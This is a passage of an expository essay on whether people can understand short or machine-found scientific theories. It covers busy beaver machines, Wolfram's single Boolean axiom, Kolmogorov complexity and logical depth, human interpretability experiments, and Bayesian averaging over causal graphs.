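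The version that represented ellipses predicted orbits better because it uses many positions, which makes it less sensitive to noise. A machine that selected theories only for accuracy on these data would choose Kepler's over Newton's. Both theories are short, but only Newton's applies to falling apples and tides. A machine would need data on phenomena like these before it could assign Newton's law a higher posterior.

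### Easy cases and the limits of the search

So far, short theories have worked best in mechanics and astronomy, where a few measurable quantities interact in the same way everywhere. They have worked reasonably well for single processes inside larger systems, such as cloud cover, and worst where the outcome depends on many details, as with proteins and global weather.

The successes partly reflect which problems researchers chose. Feynman's equations were in a textbook because they are short. Fang and colleagues generated their experiments from Newtonian mechanics, so a short theory was certain to exist. Lemos and colleagues used real data, but they built Newton's second and third laws into the network and left only the force law to find. For clouds, researchers first used a neural network to identify the five most useful inputs, then selected the accurate, readable and physically sensible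 equations from about 600.

The programs also limit the length of the formulas they can find. Vafa and colleagues let PySR use at most 20 nodes, Lemos and colleagues allowed 40, and the gravitational-wave study allowed 80. Searching for longer formulas quickly becomes impractical, because ten symbols can form 10¹³ strings of length 13 and 10⁴⁰ strings of length 40. If the best theory of some phenomenon had a thousand nodes, these searches could not have found it and would have returned a shorter approximation.

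Problems where nobody knew the formula beforehand are therefore more informative. Cloud cover is one such problem, and the concentration of dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of the mass in the universe, is another. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes how researchers trained a network on a detailed simulation and used symbolic regression to extract a new formula that predicts this concentration from the mass of nearby structures. Both cases show that machines can find short, useful theories that people had missed. But for clouds, where researchers measured the whole curve of accuracy against complexity, the longer theory was more accurate.

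## Why a short theory can be hard to understand

Newton's law of gravitation takes one line, and most physicists would say they understand it, partly because people have spent three centuries working out its consequences and teaching them. Another theory just as short can be nearly impossible to understand, and a longer version of it can be much easier. Very small computer programs are good examples because we can measure their length exactly and nothing about them is hidden.

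### Ten instructions and 47 million steps

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. This table completely describes one that has two symbols and five states:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
| B | 1RC | 1RB |
| C | 1RD | 0LE |
| D | 1LA | 1LD |
| E | halt | 0LA |

The entry 1RB means "write a 1, move one cell to the right and switch to state B". The machine starts in state A on a tape of 0s. Each of the ten entries has 24 possible values (two symbols, two directions and six next states, counting "halt"), so there are 24¹⁰ possible tables, or about 63 trillion. Specifying one of them takes 46 bits, which by Shannon's estimate is as much information as 46 letters of English.

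A reader with only the table can work out the next step from any position. The first four steps, for example, write four 1s. A careful reader can also see that the machine halts only when it reads a 0 in state E. It enters state E only from state C, so to halt it must read a 1 in state C with a 0 immediately to the left. The machine does this after 47,176,870 steps, but nothing in the table indicates whether it will ever happen.

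Pascal Michel (2009), in *The Busy Beaver Competition*, gives a longer description that makes the machine's behaviour much clearer. The machine works in rounds, and each round starts with an unbroken row of n 1s on the tape:

- If n is a multiple of 3, the next row has 5n/3 + 6 ones.
- If n leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, the next row has (5n + 22)/3 ones.
- If n leaves a remainder of 2, the machine halts.

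Starting from an empty tape, the machine produces rows of 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284 ones. The last number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. A round that starts with n ones takes roughly 5n²/9 steps, so the one that starts with 7,366 takes about 30 million. Anyone with a calculator can check the sequence in ten minutes. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, the rules closely resemble the halving-and-tripling procedure that takes 111 steps from 27. The rules weren't obvious even to specialists. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *5-state busy beaver winner*, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock reported the machine in February 1990, and Michael Buro first demonstrated the rules that November.

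The rules still don't explain why the machine lasts so long. If the remainders were random, a run like this would occur about once in 200 attempts. But this machine is the longest-running of trillions, so there may be no explanation beyond luck.

Proving that this five-state machine holds the record for running longest before halting was much harder than explaining what it does. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues showed that every other five-state machine either halts no later or never halts (*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, 2025). They first reduced the problem to 181,385,789 machines by removing duplicates and ignoring instructions that a machine never reaches. Hundreds of people joined the online project, which began in 2022. The proof, finished in 2024 in the proof assistant Coq, has about 27,000 lines and imports another 10,500. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs,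 including one that settles into a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps.

A six-state machine's table takes 58 bits, yet whether the machine ever halts can be an open problem. One such machine, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly replaces x with 3x/2 if x is even or (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. It halts only if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the six-state problem as unsolved because nobody has proved whether Antihydra halts. theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on the social network Mathstodon that someone had used GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, a version of set theory, leads to a contradiction. Its table takes fewer than 4,000 bits. If New Foundations is consistent, no proof within that theory can show that the machine runs forever.

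### One axiom for Boolean algebra

Mathematicians have found similarly short theories of logic. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". All of it can be built from a single operation, Nand, which gives "false" if both inputs are true and "true" otherwise. In 2000 Wolfram found that one axiom is enough, writing Nand as a dot:

((p·q)·r)·(p·((p·r)·p)) = r

MathWorld reports that there are 288,684 candidates with this many operations and variables, and that no smaller axiom works. A reader can confirm in a few minutes that the equation is true of Nand by trying all eight combinations of true and false. Deriving every other law of Boolean algebra from it is much harder.

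Wolfram, in *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, describes a computer-generated proof with 307 steps. Just deriving p·q = q·p, meaning that the order of the inputs doesn't matter, takes 104 steps when the derivation reuses lemmas (intermediate results) and 83,314 when it uses only the axiom. The expressions in the middle of the longer derivation contain tens of thousands of symbols. Wolfram writes that in a quarter of a century nobody, himself included, has made much headway in understanding the proof.

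A textbook might instead start from eight laws. Four of them state that order doesn't matter for "and" or for "or", and that each distributes over the other, much as multiplication distributes over addition. The other four describe "true", "false" and "not". A student can then prove that "p or p" equals p in five steps:

p = p or false = p or (p and not p) = (p or p) and (p or not p) = (p or p) and true = p or p

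Ignoring brackets, the eight laws take 62 symbols and Wolfram's axiom takes 15. Defining "and", "or", "not", "true" and "false" in terms of Nand takes another 40, so someone who wants to use those familiar terms needs 55 symbols in all.

The two versions have the same consequences, so no observation could distinguish them. A machine that halves a theory's prior for each extra bit would therefore choose between them by length alone. The single axiom is seven symbols shorter than the textbook laws, so at about three bits per symbol, the machine would assign it about two million times the probability.

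### Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth

The formal measure of brevity is **Kolmogorov complexity**. Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program, and write |p| for the length of program p in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

No general method can compute K, because some shorter program might still be running and might eventually output x. But the length of any program that outputs x is an upper limit on K.

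People can understand one program far better than another of the same length. Rule 30, the cellular automaton described earlier, and Rule 90 each take eight bits to specify. In Rule 90, a cell turns black exactly when its two neighbours differ in colour. Starting from a single black cell, Rule 90 produces a pattern of nested triangles. The number of black cells after t steps is 2 raised to the number of 1s in t's binary form. One million has seven 1s in binary, so we can calculate that there are exactly 128 black cells after a million steps without running the automaton. Its centre column is white after the first row. For Rule 30, people have no comparable formula for the centre column and generally calculate it row by row.

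The physicist Charles Bennett proposed **logical depth** to measure this kind of difficulty. His first idea was to use the running time of the shortest program. As *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) explains, the trouble is that a program only a few bits longer might produce the same output much faster. Bennett therefore allowed programs up to s bits longer than the shortest. With T(p) for the running time of p, the depth of x is then

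depth_s(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }

His final definition, given in *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), instead takes the fastest program for x that nobody could shorten by more than s bits.

The five-state champion shows why the allowance matters. When it halts, its tape holds a regular pattern, mostly the block 001 repeated 4,095 times. A slightly longer program could print that pattern in about 12,000 steps, so the tape isn't deep even though the machine took 47 million steps to write it. A random string isn't deep either, because its shortest program is essentially a copy of the string. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) gives the centre column of a simple cellular automaton as an example of depth. A short program generates N cells of it but takes about N² operations. For a million cells of Rule 30, that is about a trillion operations, unless someone finds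 a shortcut.

Depth explains why a short law can have consequences that nobody can work out by hand, but it doesn't explain why Wolfram's axiom is hard to understand. Wolfram (2018) notes in *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding* that a computer can generate the proof in under a minute and that checking each step is straightforward. The proof takes little computation, but people still don't understand the result.

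### Charging for running time

If short theories can take too long to unfold, one remedy is to penalise running time as well as length. Leonid Levin's measure Kt does this:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ T(p) : U(p) = x }

Each doubling of the running time counts as one extra bit of length. Jürgen Schmidhuber's **speed prior** applies the same idea to prediction by giving fast programs more weight. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) describes a version based on Kt, in which each program p that produces the data gets weight 2^(−|p|)/T(p). A program that takes a thousand times longer than another of the same length therefore gets a thousandth of the weight.

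Kt's penalty for running time is small because a logarithm grows very slowly. The champion's 47 million steps add only 25.5 bits to the 46 bits of its table. Michel's rules reduce those steps to 15 short calculations, which makes the machine far easier for a person to understand but saves only about 20 bits under Kt. Stating the rules could use up much of that saving. Computing a million cells of Rule 30 with a trillion operations adds 40 bits, while printing the cells from a list takes a million bits. The short rule therefore still scores far better under Kt, even though nobody understands why it produces the pattern it does.

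A much larger penalty for each computation step wouldn't help. If every step added a full bit to the score, a list of the cells would score better than Rule 30, because printing a million cells takes far fewer steps than calculating them. The reader would then have a million bits of data instead of a theory.

Penalising theories for computing time does help in some cases. A minute of computing is about 10¹¹ steps, which counts as 37 bits, and Wolfram's axiom is only 21 bits shorter than the textbook laws. A machine that had to rediscover the derivation whenever it needed a familiar law might therefore do better to write the law down, which would make its theory look more like a textbook. But it would keep the laws that saved it the most work, and people might not recognise them. I think penalising time mostly produces theories that are quick to compute with. It makes them easier to understand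 when the machine's shortcuts happen to be ones that people can use too.

### What a longer text adds

Much of a reader's difficulty depends on what they already know. **Conditional Kolmogorov complexity**, K(x | y), formally measures part of this. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y, which here is the reader's existing knowledge. The eight laws of Boolean algebra are easier to understand partly because everyone who speaks English has used "and", "or" and "not". Wolfram notes that no human language seems to have a word for Nand. He also searched the mathematical literature for the most important lemmas of his proof and found only p·q = q·p.

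But conditional complexity doesn't measure the reader's effort. Given Wolfram's axiom, a short program can list every law of Boolean algebra, so by this measure the laws add almost nothing to the axiom. A person who has the axiom still has to work through the 104 steps of the proof.

The shortest descriptions also leave out redundancy, which readers use to catch mistakes. If a printer changed the D in the champion's entry 1RD to a C, the machine would move right forever, writing 1s, but the table would still look normal. If the printer changed a number in Michel's rules, an attentive reader would notice that the list of row lengths no longer matched them. Worked examples are redundant, since anyone could derive them from the rules, but they let readers check that they have understood the rules.

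Names and well-chosen lemmas can help too, though less reliably. Wolfram found one theorem that takes 56 steps to prove from his axiom. Adding p·q = q·p as a second axiom reduced the proof to 18 steps, and adding one more lemma reduced it to nine, but he still found the steps remarkably hard to follow. He also concluded that naming the expressions that recur most often in the proof would neither shorten it much nor make it easier to understand. A name saves effort only if the reader can learn what it stands for and use it elsewhere. "Prime number" meets both conditions, but a name for a 60-symbol Nand expression probably wouldn't. The compact and readable editions of the 2026 Riemann proof involve similar choices about what to spell out.

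### When compression helps people

The best argument for short theories is that a program can't compress data much unless the data contain a real pattern, and people are good at learning patterns. Vector notation made Maxwell's equations much shorter. Physics students now learn it in their first or second year and use it again for fluids and gravity, so it is well worth the effort. The busy beaver project also supports this argument. Blanchard and colleagues dealt with all but 13 of 181 million machines by finding general methods that each settle a large family of them, so they didn't have to treat every machine as a separate problem.

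Still, finding a pattern in proofs doesn't always make them easy to understand. Wolfram generated proofs of 1,341 small theorems from his axiom. They used about 200,000 lemmas in total, but only about 1,200 different ones, and 49 of these appeared in every proof. This repetition compresses the proofs a great deal. But when he added all 49 as axioms, the derivation of p·q = q·p still needed 51 lemmas and seemed no easier to understand. The shared lemmas didn't connect to the rest of each proof in any uniform way, so learning them helped little with the next theorem. The language models he tried around the start of 2025 didn't help either, though today's models are far better at mathematics and might find a more natural proof.

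The argument therefore works best when one pattern answers many questions and each answer takes only a few steps. Newton's law meets both conditions for planets and falling apples, but only the first for a cluster of a thousand stars. Rule 90 also meets both, but as far as anyone knows, Rule 30 meets neither.

Theories of nature should often be easier to understand than these programs. People chose the five-state champion because it runs for so long, and Wolfram chose his axiom because it is so short. A machine with limited computing power that chooses theories by how well they explain measurements is not especially likely to select such extreme cases. But if it prefers shorter theories, it can still choose the harder to read of two versions that predict equally well, even if that version is only seven symbols shorter.

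## How much of a theory people can follow: the experiments

A theory's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand, so researchers have also tested readers directly. They give people a program, a set of rules or a formula and measure how well those people can predict its output, find mistakes in it or apply it to new cases. Nearly all of this material fits on one screen, so the tests are better evidence of what slows readers down than of how large a theory they could eventually master.

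### Finding errors in AI-written code

Some of the best recent evidence comes from software, where people are already responsible for programs that an AI wrote. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave 35 students, academics and professional developers small Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. Each participant wrote one program alone and another with a language model. For a third task, they read the description but wrote no program. The researchers then planted four or five errors in each person's two programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them.

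| Program | Planted errors found | Adjusted average time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with a language model | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

People who prompt for code, run it and fix it apparently get much of the understanding that they would get from writing it. Someone who receives a machine's finished theory is in a position closer to that of the participants in the last row. Those participants could decide when to stop, but they still missed a third of the errors. Of the 134 places they marked, 17 were not errors.

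People didn't always notice the difference in their own understanding. Of the 33 who rated their understanding, 18 gave the same rating for the program they wrote alone and the one they wrote with the model. Each task required only a single method (a short, self-contained piece of a program). Three participants who saw little difference at this size expected a larger one in bigger programs.

Other studies suggest they are right to worry. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), 15 people working on an existing code base got more done with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but understood the code no better. Ten of them said Copilot hadn't helped them understand it. Oertel and colleagues also cite a study of 54 students by Balepur and colleagues, in which those who built a website with a coding agent knew much less about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

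There is less evidence about how well people understand AI-written proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) predicts that they will be harder to read because their steps refer back to more distant results, but it infers this from the proofs' structure. *Explorable Proofs* (2026), a study of software for reading proofs, used a test that would suit this question. Participants answered questions from memory about how a proof's steps depend on each other, which assumptions the proof needs and what strategies related proofs share.

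### Four variables at once

The psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues looked for a more basic limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They showed graphs of statistical interactions to academics who were used to such data and asked them to interpret the graphs. In a two-way interaction, for example, a fertiliser might help more in wet years than in dry ones. If that difference is larger on clay than on sand, the interaction is three-way, and a reader has to consider all three variables together to describe it.

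Participants were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones. With five-way interactions they did no better than chance. Their confidence also fell, according to a University of Queensland (2005) announcement. The university warned that an overloaded worker might fall back on a simplified version of a task and make the wrong decision.

This limit applies only to variables that interact. In a sparse causal model where each quantity has three direct causes, the relation between each quantity and its causes stays within the limit. The cloud-cover equation that PySR found has five inputs, but it adds separate terms, so a reader can take them one at a time. A list of thousands of genetic variants, each of which adds a little to a person's height, is tedious but not confusing. A theory of the liver cell in which five proteins matter only in combination would be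 much harder to follow, even if it were short.

*The Magical Mystery Four* puts the capacity of young adults' working memory at three to five meaningful items. Experts partly get around this limit by treating several things as one item. A physicist, for example, can think about a system's energy without keeping track of every mass and speed that contributes to it. This takes practice, and a newly defined term can be a burden at first.

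### New terms cost more than extra lines

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how hard explanations are for people to follow. They wrote rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Under one rule, for example, an alien might want spices when the weather is sunny and it is calm. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, check one, or decide whether one would still be right if a single fact about the alien changed.

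The rule sets had between two and ten lines and up to five newly defined concepts. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each new concept added about six. Repeating a condition in several lines made no clear difference. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a recurring combination of conditions in full than when the rules gave it a name and used that instead.

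Lage and colleagues found that more complex rules made people slower but had no clear effect on accuracy. They had told participants to put accuracy first, and they analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. Questions about a changed fact were harder than choosing a recommendation, however long the rules were. Answering those questions is also the closest of the three tasks to what an auditor would want to do with a theory.

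Programs show a similar pattern. In the first experiment in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), 78 cognitive science students read short programs that defined family relationships under meaningless names. One version of "great-grandparent" listed all eight combinations of mothers and fathers, while a shorter version defined "parent" first and needed only three rules. Shorter programs didn't help the students in general, but there was weak evidence that the three-rule version helped when "mother" and "father" also had meaningless names.

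The hardest relationship was "ancestor", which has only four rules but is defined in terms of itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor). Only 32 students named it correctly, compared with 54 for "great-grandparent". Students always saw "ancestor" last, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. Those who recognised it answered an average of 5.75 out of 7 questions correctly, while those who gave a wrong name averaged 3.08. Recognising a familiar idea may have made the questions easier, or the better students may have been better at both naming the relationship and answering the questions.

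### Visible formulas and unnoticed mistakes

Letting people read a theory makes it safer only if they notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a formula that added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. The formula had two features for some people and eight for others. In each group, some people saw the amounts and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone got the same predictions.

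People who could see the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who could see all eight amounts were the worst, behind even the people who couldn't see inside the formula.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. Participants who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the price less than those who couldn't. The same thing happened with 750 new participants when the researchers scaled the prices down from New York levels to typical American ones.

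Information overload is the most likely explanation. In a third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the formula, and those who could then read it corrected its mistakes better than similar participants in the earlier experiments. In a fourth, the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual, and participants who could see the formula did almost as well as those who couldn't. So the participants, all laypeople, could recognise the mistake but tended to overlook it when they had a formula to study. A specialist who routinely tries extreme cases might do better, but a theory with thousands of terms would also have far more unusual cases to try.

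### Rules that people learned from a machine

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard for machine learning, under which a program should teach people what it has learned so that they do better than they would by studying the data alone. Muggleton and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by disguising "grandparent" as a rule about which imaginary chemicals react to give off heat.

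Twenty-two students tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 answered an average of 1.76 out of 7 questions correctly. After they read the four-line rule that a program had learned from the same examples, their average rose to 5.24. Practice can't explain most of this improvement, because another 21 students who saw the rule straight away averaged 4.33.

This is encouraging for the idea of a machine scientist, because it shows that people can use a rule they could not have found. But the rule had the same structure as one everybody learns as a child, and a machine's theory of the liver cell may have no familiar counterpart.

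Seeing a learned rule can also make people perform worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, used a disguised version of noughts and crosses to compare two groups of 29 people, all with middling scores beforehand. Both groups practised on game positions and saw the correct moves, but only one also received explanations based on rules that a program had learned.

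The rule for winning in two moves was to create two threats at once while leaving the opponent with none. People who were given this rule did better than those who practised without it. The rule for winning in three moves was much longer, and people who were given it did worse than those who had no explanation. Explanations made no difference for immediate wins.

Ai and colleagues suggest that a rule helps only inside a "cognitive window". It must be small enough to learn, and applying it must take less mental effort than solving the problem directly. They measure size by counting the possible programs with n clauses (single rules). With m templates for a clause, p basic concepts and at most j conditions per clause, the number is

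mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

The game had four templates, two basic concepts and at most two conditions, which gives 4ⁿ × 2³ⁿ = 2⁵ⁿ possibilities for n clauses, or five bits per clause. The researchers used participants' written descriptions of their strategies to estimate that the online group could manage two clauses (10 bits) and a group of students four (20 bits). The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses, or 35 bits, which is fewer than the 46 needed to specify the five-state busy beaver.

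These figures are too tentative to use as general limits. They come from one game and a session of about an hour, and the researchers estimated them from some of the same people whose results they were meant to explain. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. The researchers suggest teaching a long rule in smaller steps, which might have made the harmful explanation useful.

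### AlphaZero's ideas and four grandmasters

Experts with decades of practice can learn some ideas that a machine developed without human help. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for such ideas in the neural network of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns of activity that corresponded to strategic concepts. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and if it fit AlphaZero's games better than it fit human games.

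Four top grandmasters first attempted puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in similar positions, and finally attempted new puzzles. All four improved their scores, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each had only about a dozen puzzles before and after the teaching, so the smallest gain was a single puzzle. The experiment also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's moves.

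The grandmasters learned from examples, not from a written statement of each concept, so they could recognise when an idea applied without necessarily being able to explain why it worked. Schut and colleagues had also selected the concepts for being teachable, which means the result is little evidence about whether people could learn the ones they discarded. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, give a reason for caution about those. In another chess network of grandmaster strength, they detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that drive its best play.

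### What carries over to expert communities

Lage and colleagues' participants spent about six seconds on each new concept and would never need it again, while a specialist can learn a term once and use it for a whole career. New vocabulary should therefore burden a scientific field much less, provided that the terms keep their meanings. If a machine redefined its terms every time it updated its theory, even specialists would have to keep relearning them.

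The limit on interacting variables probably carries over better, because Halford and colleagues tested people who already worked with such data. Training can turn several variables into one idea, but only if the variables occur together often enough for people to learn the combination. A machine could find thousands of five-way interactions that each matter in only one rare disease, and people might not see any of them often enough to learn it.

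Software can help with some of these problems. It can find the relevant lines, calculate what would happen if a fact changed, and point out unusual cases, as the note about the apartment did. The Copilot study shows the risk that people will use software to avoid understanding a theory. How they use it seems to matter, since Oertel and colleagues report that participants in that study who frequently checked the assistant's work tended to understand the code better.

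A community can also divide a theory among its members, which none of these experiments tested. This should work well when the parts are nearly independent. When they interact, somebody has to understand how they fit together, and that person is again limited by one human memory. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) raises the question of what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read. It recommends supporting readable papers and summaries as carefully as the library of checked proofs.

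The largest uncertainty is scale, because the experiments used no more than about ten lines of rules. At one second per line, reading all of a ten-million-line theory to answer one question would take almost four months without a break. Readers could avoid this if an index picked out the twenty lines that mattered, but the experiments can't show how often they would notice that the index had missed a relevant line.

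## When the answer is a weighted mixture of many small theories

Participants in the reading experiments saw one program or one set of rules at a time, but a Bayesian machine combines many theories to produce its answer. Each theory might fit on an index card, but there could still be too many for anyone to read in a lifetime.

### Why a careful reasoner averages

The machine's prediction is a **posterior mixture**, an average over all its theories in which each one counts in proportion to its posterior probability:

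P(y | x, D) = Σₕ P(h | D) × P(y | x, h)

Here y is a possible answer, x is the question, D is the data so far, and the sum runs over every theory h. Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging.

Suppose three theories about a new drug have posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and predict a 1%, 5% and 60% risk of liver damage. The weighted average risk is 14%. Someone who used only the most likely theory would say 1%, as if the other two had been ruled out. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues warn in *Bayesian model averaging*, a 1999 tutorial, that this habit leads to decisions "more risky than one thinks they are".

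Averaging also has a mathematical justification. Suppose the true theory is among the candidates and has prior probability w. Then the mixture's expected total squared error over all future predictions is at most ln(1/w), according to *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*. For a theory 30 bits long, w is about one in a billion, so the limit is about 21. For a machine that always uses its single likeliest theory, *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* gives a limit proportional to 1/w, which here is on the order of a billion, and in some examples the error is that large.

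Those are worst cases. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) points out that with a lot of data, averaging usually gains little over choosing the best model, and that the results can be poor if every model is far from the truth. But in practice the best model often has a probability well below 1, according to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024).

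Averages can also count the same idea twice. If three models start with equal weight and two of them are nearly identical, the view they share gets two-thirds of the weight before any data arrive. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) describes this problem in physics and cites a study of about 40 climate models, where researchers had to estimate how closely the models were related before setting the weights.

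### A million theories that each fit on a card

There might be 20 open yes-or-no questions about a mechanism in a cell, such as whether one protein switches on another. A theory answers all 20, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible theories. In this example, the questions are independent, and the data give one answer to each a probability of 0.6.

The most likely theory gives the favoured answer to all 20 questions. Its probability is 0.6²⁰, which is less than 0.004%, and we should expect eight of its answers to be wrong. A reader would need the 197,000 most likely theories to cover half of the total probability. Reading them at one a minute would take four and a half months without a break.

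Nobody needs to read them, though. The questions are independent, so the 20 probabilities describe the whole mixture, and multiplying them gives the probability of any theory. A person could read that list in a minute and understand the machine's whole account of the mechanism.

This stops working if the answers depend on each other. Suppose a drug is toxic only when the favoured answers to questions 1 and 2 are both right. The probability of that is 0.36 if the questions are independent, 0.6 if the two answers are always both right or both wrong, and 0.2 if they are both right as rarely as possible, but the list of 20 numbers is the same in all three cases.

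Some kinds of dependence are still easy to summarise. If each answer depends only on the answer before it, 39 numbers are enough. But if any combination of answers can matter, a full description can take 1,048,575 numbers, and there may be no shorter summary.

The parts of a causal theory depend on one another. A causal graph shows such a theory as arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop. If A causes B, then B can't cause A, even through other variables, so each arrow restricts the others. There are 25 such graphs on three variables, 29,281 on five and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ on ten. Any one of the ten-variable graphs takes at most 62 bits to specify and fits on a card. Data would make most of them very improbable, but even if only one in a billion remained plausible, there would still be about four billion.

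### Samples, flow networks and a single number

A machine can use such a mixture without listing every theory in it, for example by drawing theories at random according to their posterior probabilities and averaging their predictions. With 1,000 independent draws, the standard error of the averaged probability is at most 1.6 percentage points, however many theories the mixture contains. Each draw is also a complete theory that a person can read.

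Drawing the graphs with the right probabilities is the hard part. Markov chain Monte Carlo, an older family of methods, starts from one graph and repeatedly adds or removes an arrow, tending to move toward more probable graphs. It can spend a long time among similar graphs before it finds a different group that explains the data just as well.

Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, instead build every graph from scratch. A **generative flow network** is a neural network that constructs an object piece by piece. Here it starts with no arrows and gives a probability for each arrow it could add next, and for stopping. Arrows that would close a loop get probability zero. Every graph G has a reward, its prior multiplied by its likelihood:

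R(G) = P(G) × P(D | G)

We can picture the training as water flowing through pipes from the empty graph to larger ones. At every graph, the water flowing in must equal the water flowing on to larger graphs plus the graph's reward, R(G), which drains out there. When this balance holds everywhere, the network stops at each graph with probability proportional to its reward, as the posterior requires. The arrows of a 17-arrow graph can be added in 17! (about 356 trillion) orders, and the flows along all these routes have to add up correctly. Deleu and colleagues train the network with a related condition that compares only pairs of graphs differing by one arrow, so they never have to add up the rewards of all possible graphs.

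They checked the method on five variables, where they could calculate the exact posterior by listing all 29,281 graphs. The network's estimates closely matched the exact probabilities for single arrows and for longer causal paths. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) extends the approach to the strengths of the arrows as well as their arrangement.

The results on real data were weaker. Deleu and colleagues used measurements of 11 proteins in 853 immune cells and compared the sampled graphs with a 17-arrow graph that biologists had inferred. They scored each method by how often it gave a real arrow a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 50%. The flow network scored 54%, and the six other methods scored between 48% and 55%. The low scores were probably due more to the data than to the sampling, and the biologists' graph may be incomplete.

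The flow network reached 70% with data from experiments that disturbed particular proteins, while an exact calculation by Daniel Eaton and Kevin Murphy scored 82%. The exact calculation was more accurate, but it gives only the probability of each arrow, not a whole graph that a person could read as a theory.

A machine can go further and drop the arrows too. The inference machine that Bengio and colleagues described in 2025 returns only the averaged answer. While a machine samples theories and averages their predictions, an auditor can ask to see the theories behind an answer. Once a network has learned to produce the average directly, none of its parameters belongs to any particular theory, so the auditor has no explicit theories to inspect, even if the network's averages are perfect.

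In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, users can read some of the theory in the statements that the Explainer samples. But the probabilities of those statements come from the network, and the statements cover only what seems relevant to one question.

### What the summaries leave out

The most familiar summary is the single best theory. It is easy to read, but it doesn't show how much probability the other theories have, which is more than 99.996% in the 20-question example.

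Another option is to report the probability of each link, which Friedman and Koller recommend in *Being Bayesian about Network Structure* (2000) when data are modest and many networks remain plausible. A link's probability is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all the networks that contain it. Twenty variables have about 10⁷² possible graphs but only 380 possible links, so the table fits on a few pages. The exact calculation in *Computing Posterior Probabilities of Structural Features in Bayesian Networks* (2012) needs memory proportional to n2ⁿ for n variables, which is about 21 million units for 20 variables and 32 billion for 30.

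A table of each link's probability doesn't show which links occur together. Suppose a drug could damage the liver by activating a gene that causes the damage. Each link has a probability of 50% if half the probability belongs to theories with both links and half to theories with neither. The same is true if half belongs to theories with only the first link and half to theories with only the second. But the whole path has a probability of 50% in the first case and zero in the second. Someone worried about this path can ask for its probability directly, so the table is misleading mainly about combinations that nobody thought to ask about.

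Clustering groups similar theories and shows one from each group. For causal graphs, the standard clusters are sets of graphs that no amount of passive observation can tell apart. Steven Gillispie and Michael Perlman found in 2001 that the graphs on ten variables form about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ clusters, so clustering reduces their number only by a factor of about four. The clusters can also hide the direction of a cause. "Inflammation causes pain" and "pain causes inflammation" belong to the same cluster if those are the only two variables, but only the first implies that an anti-inflammatory drug would relieve the pain.

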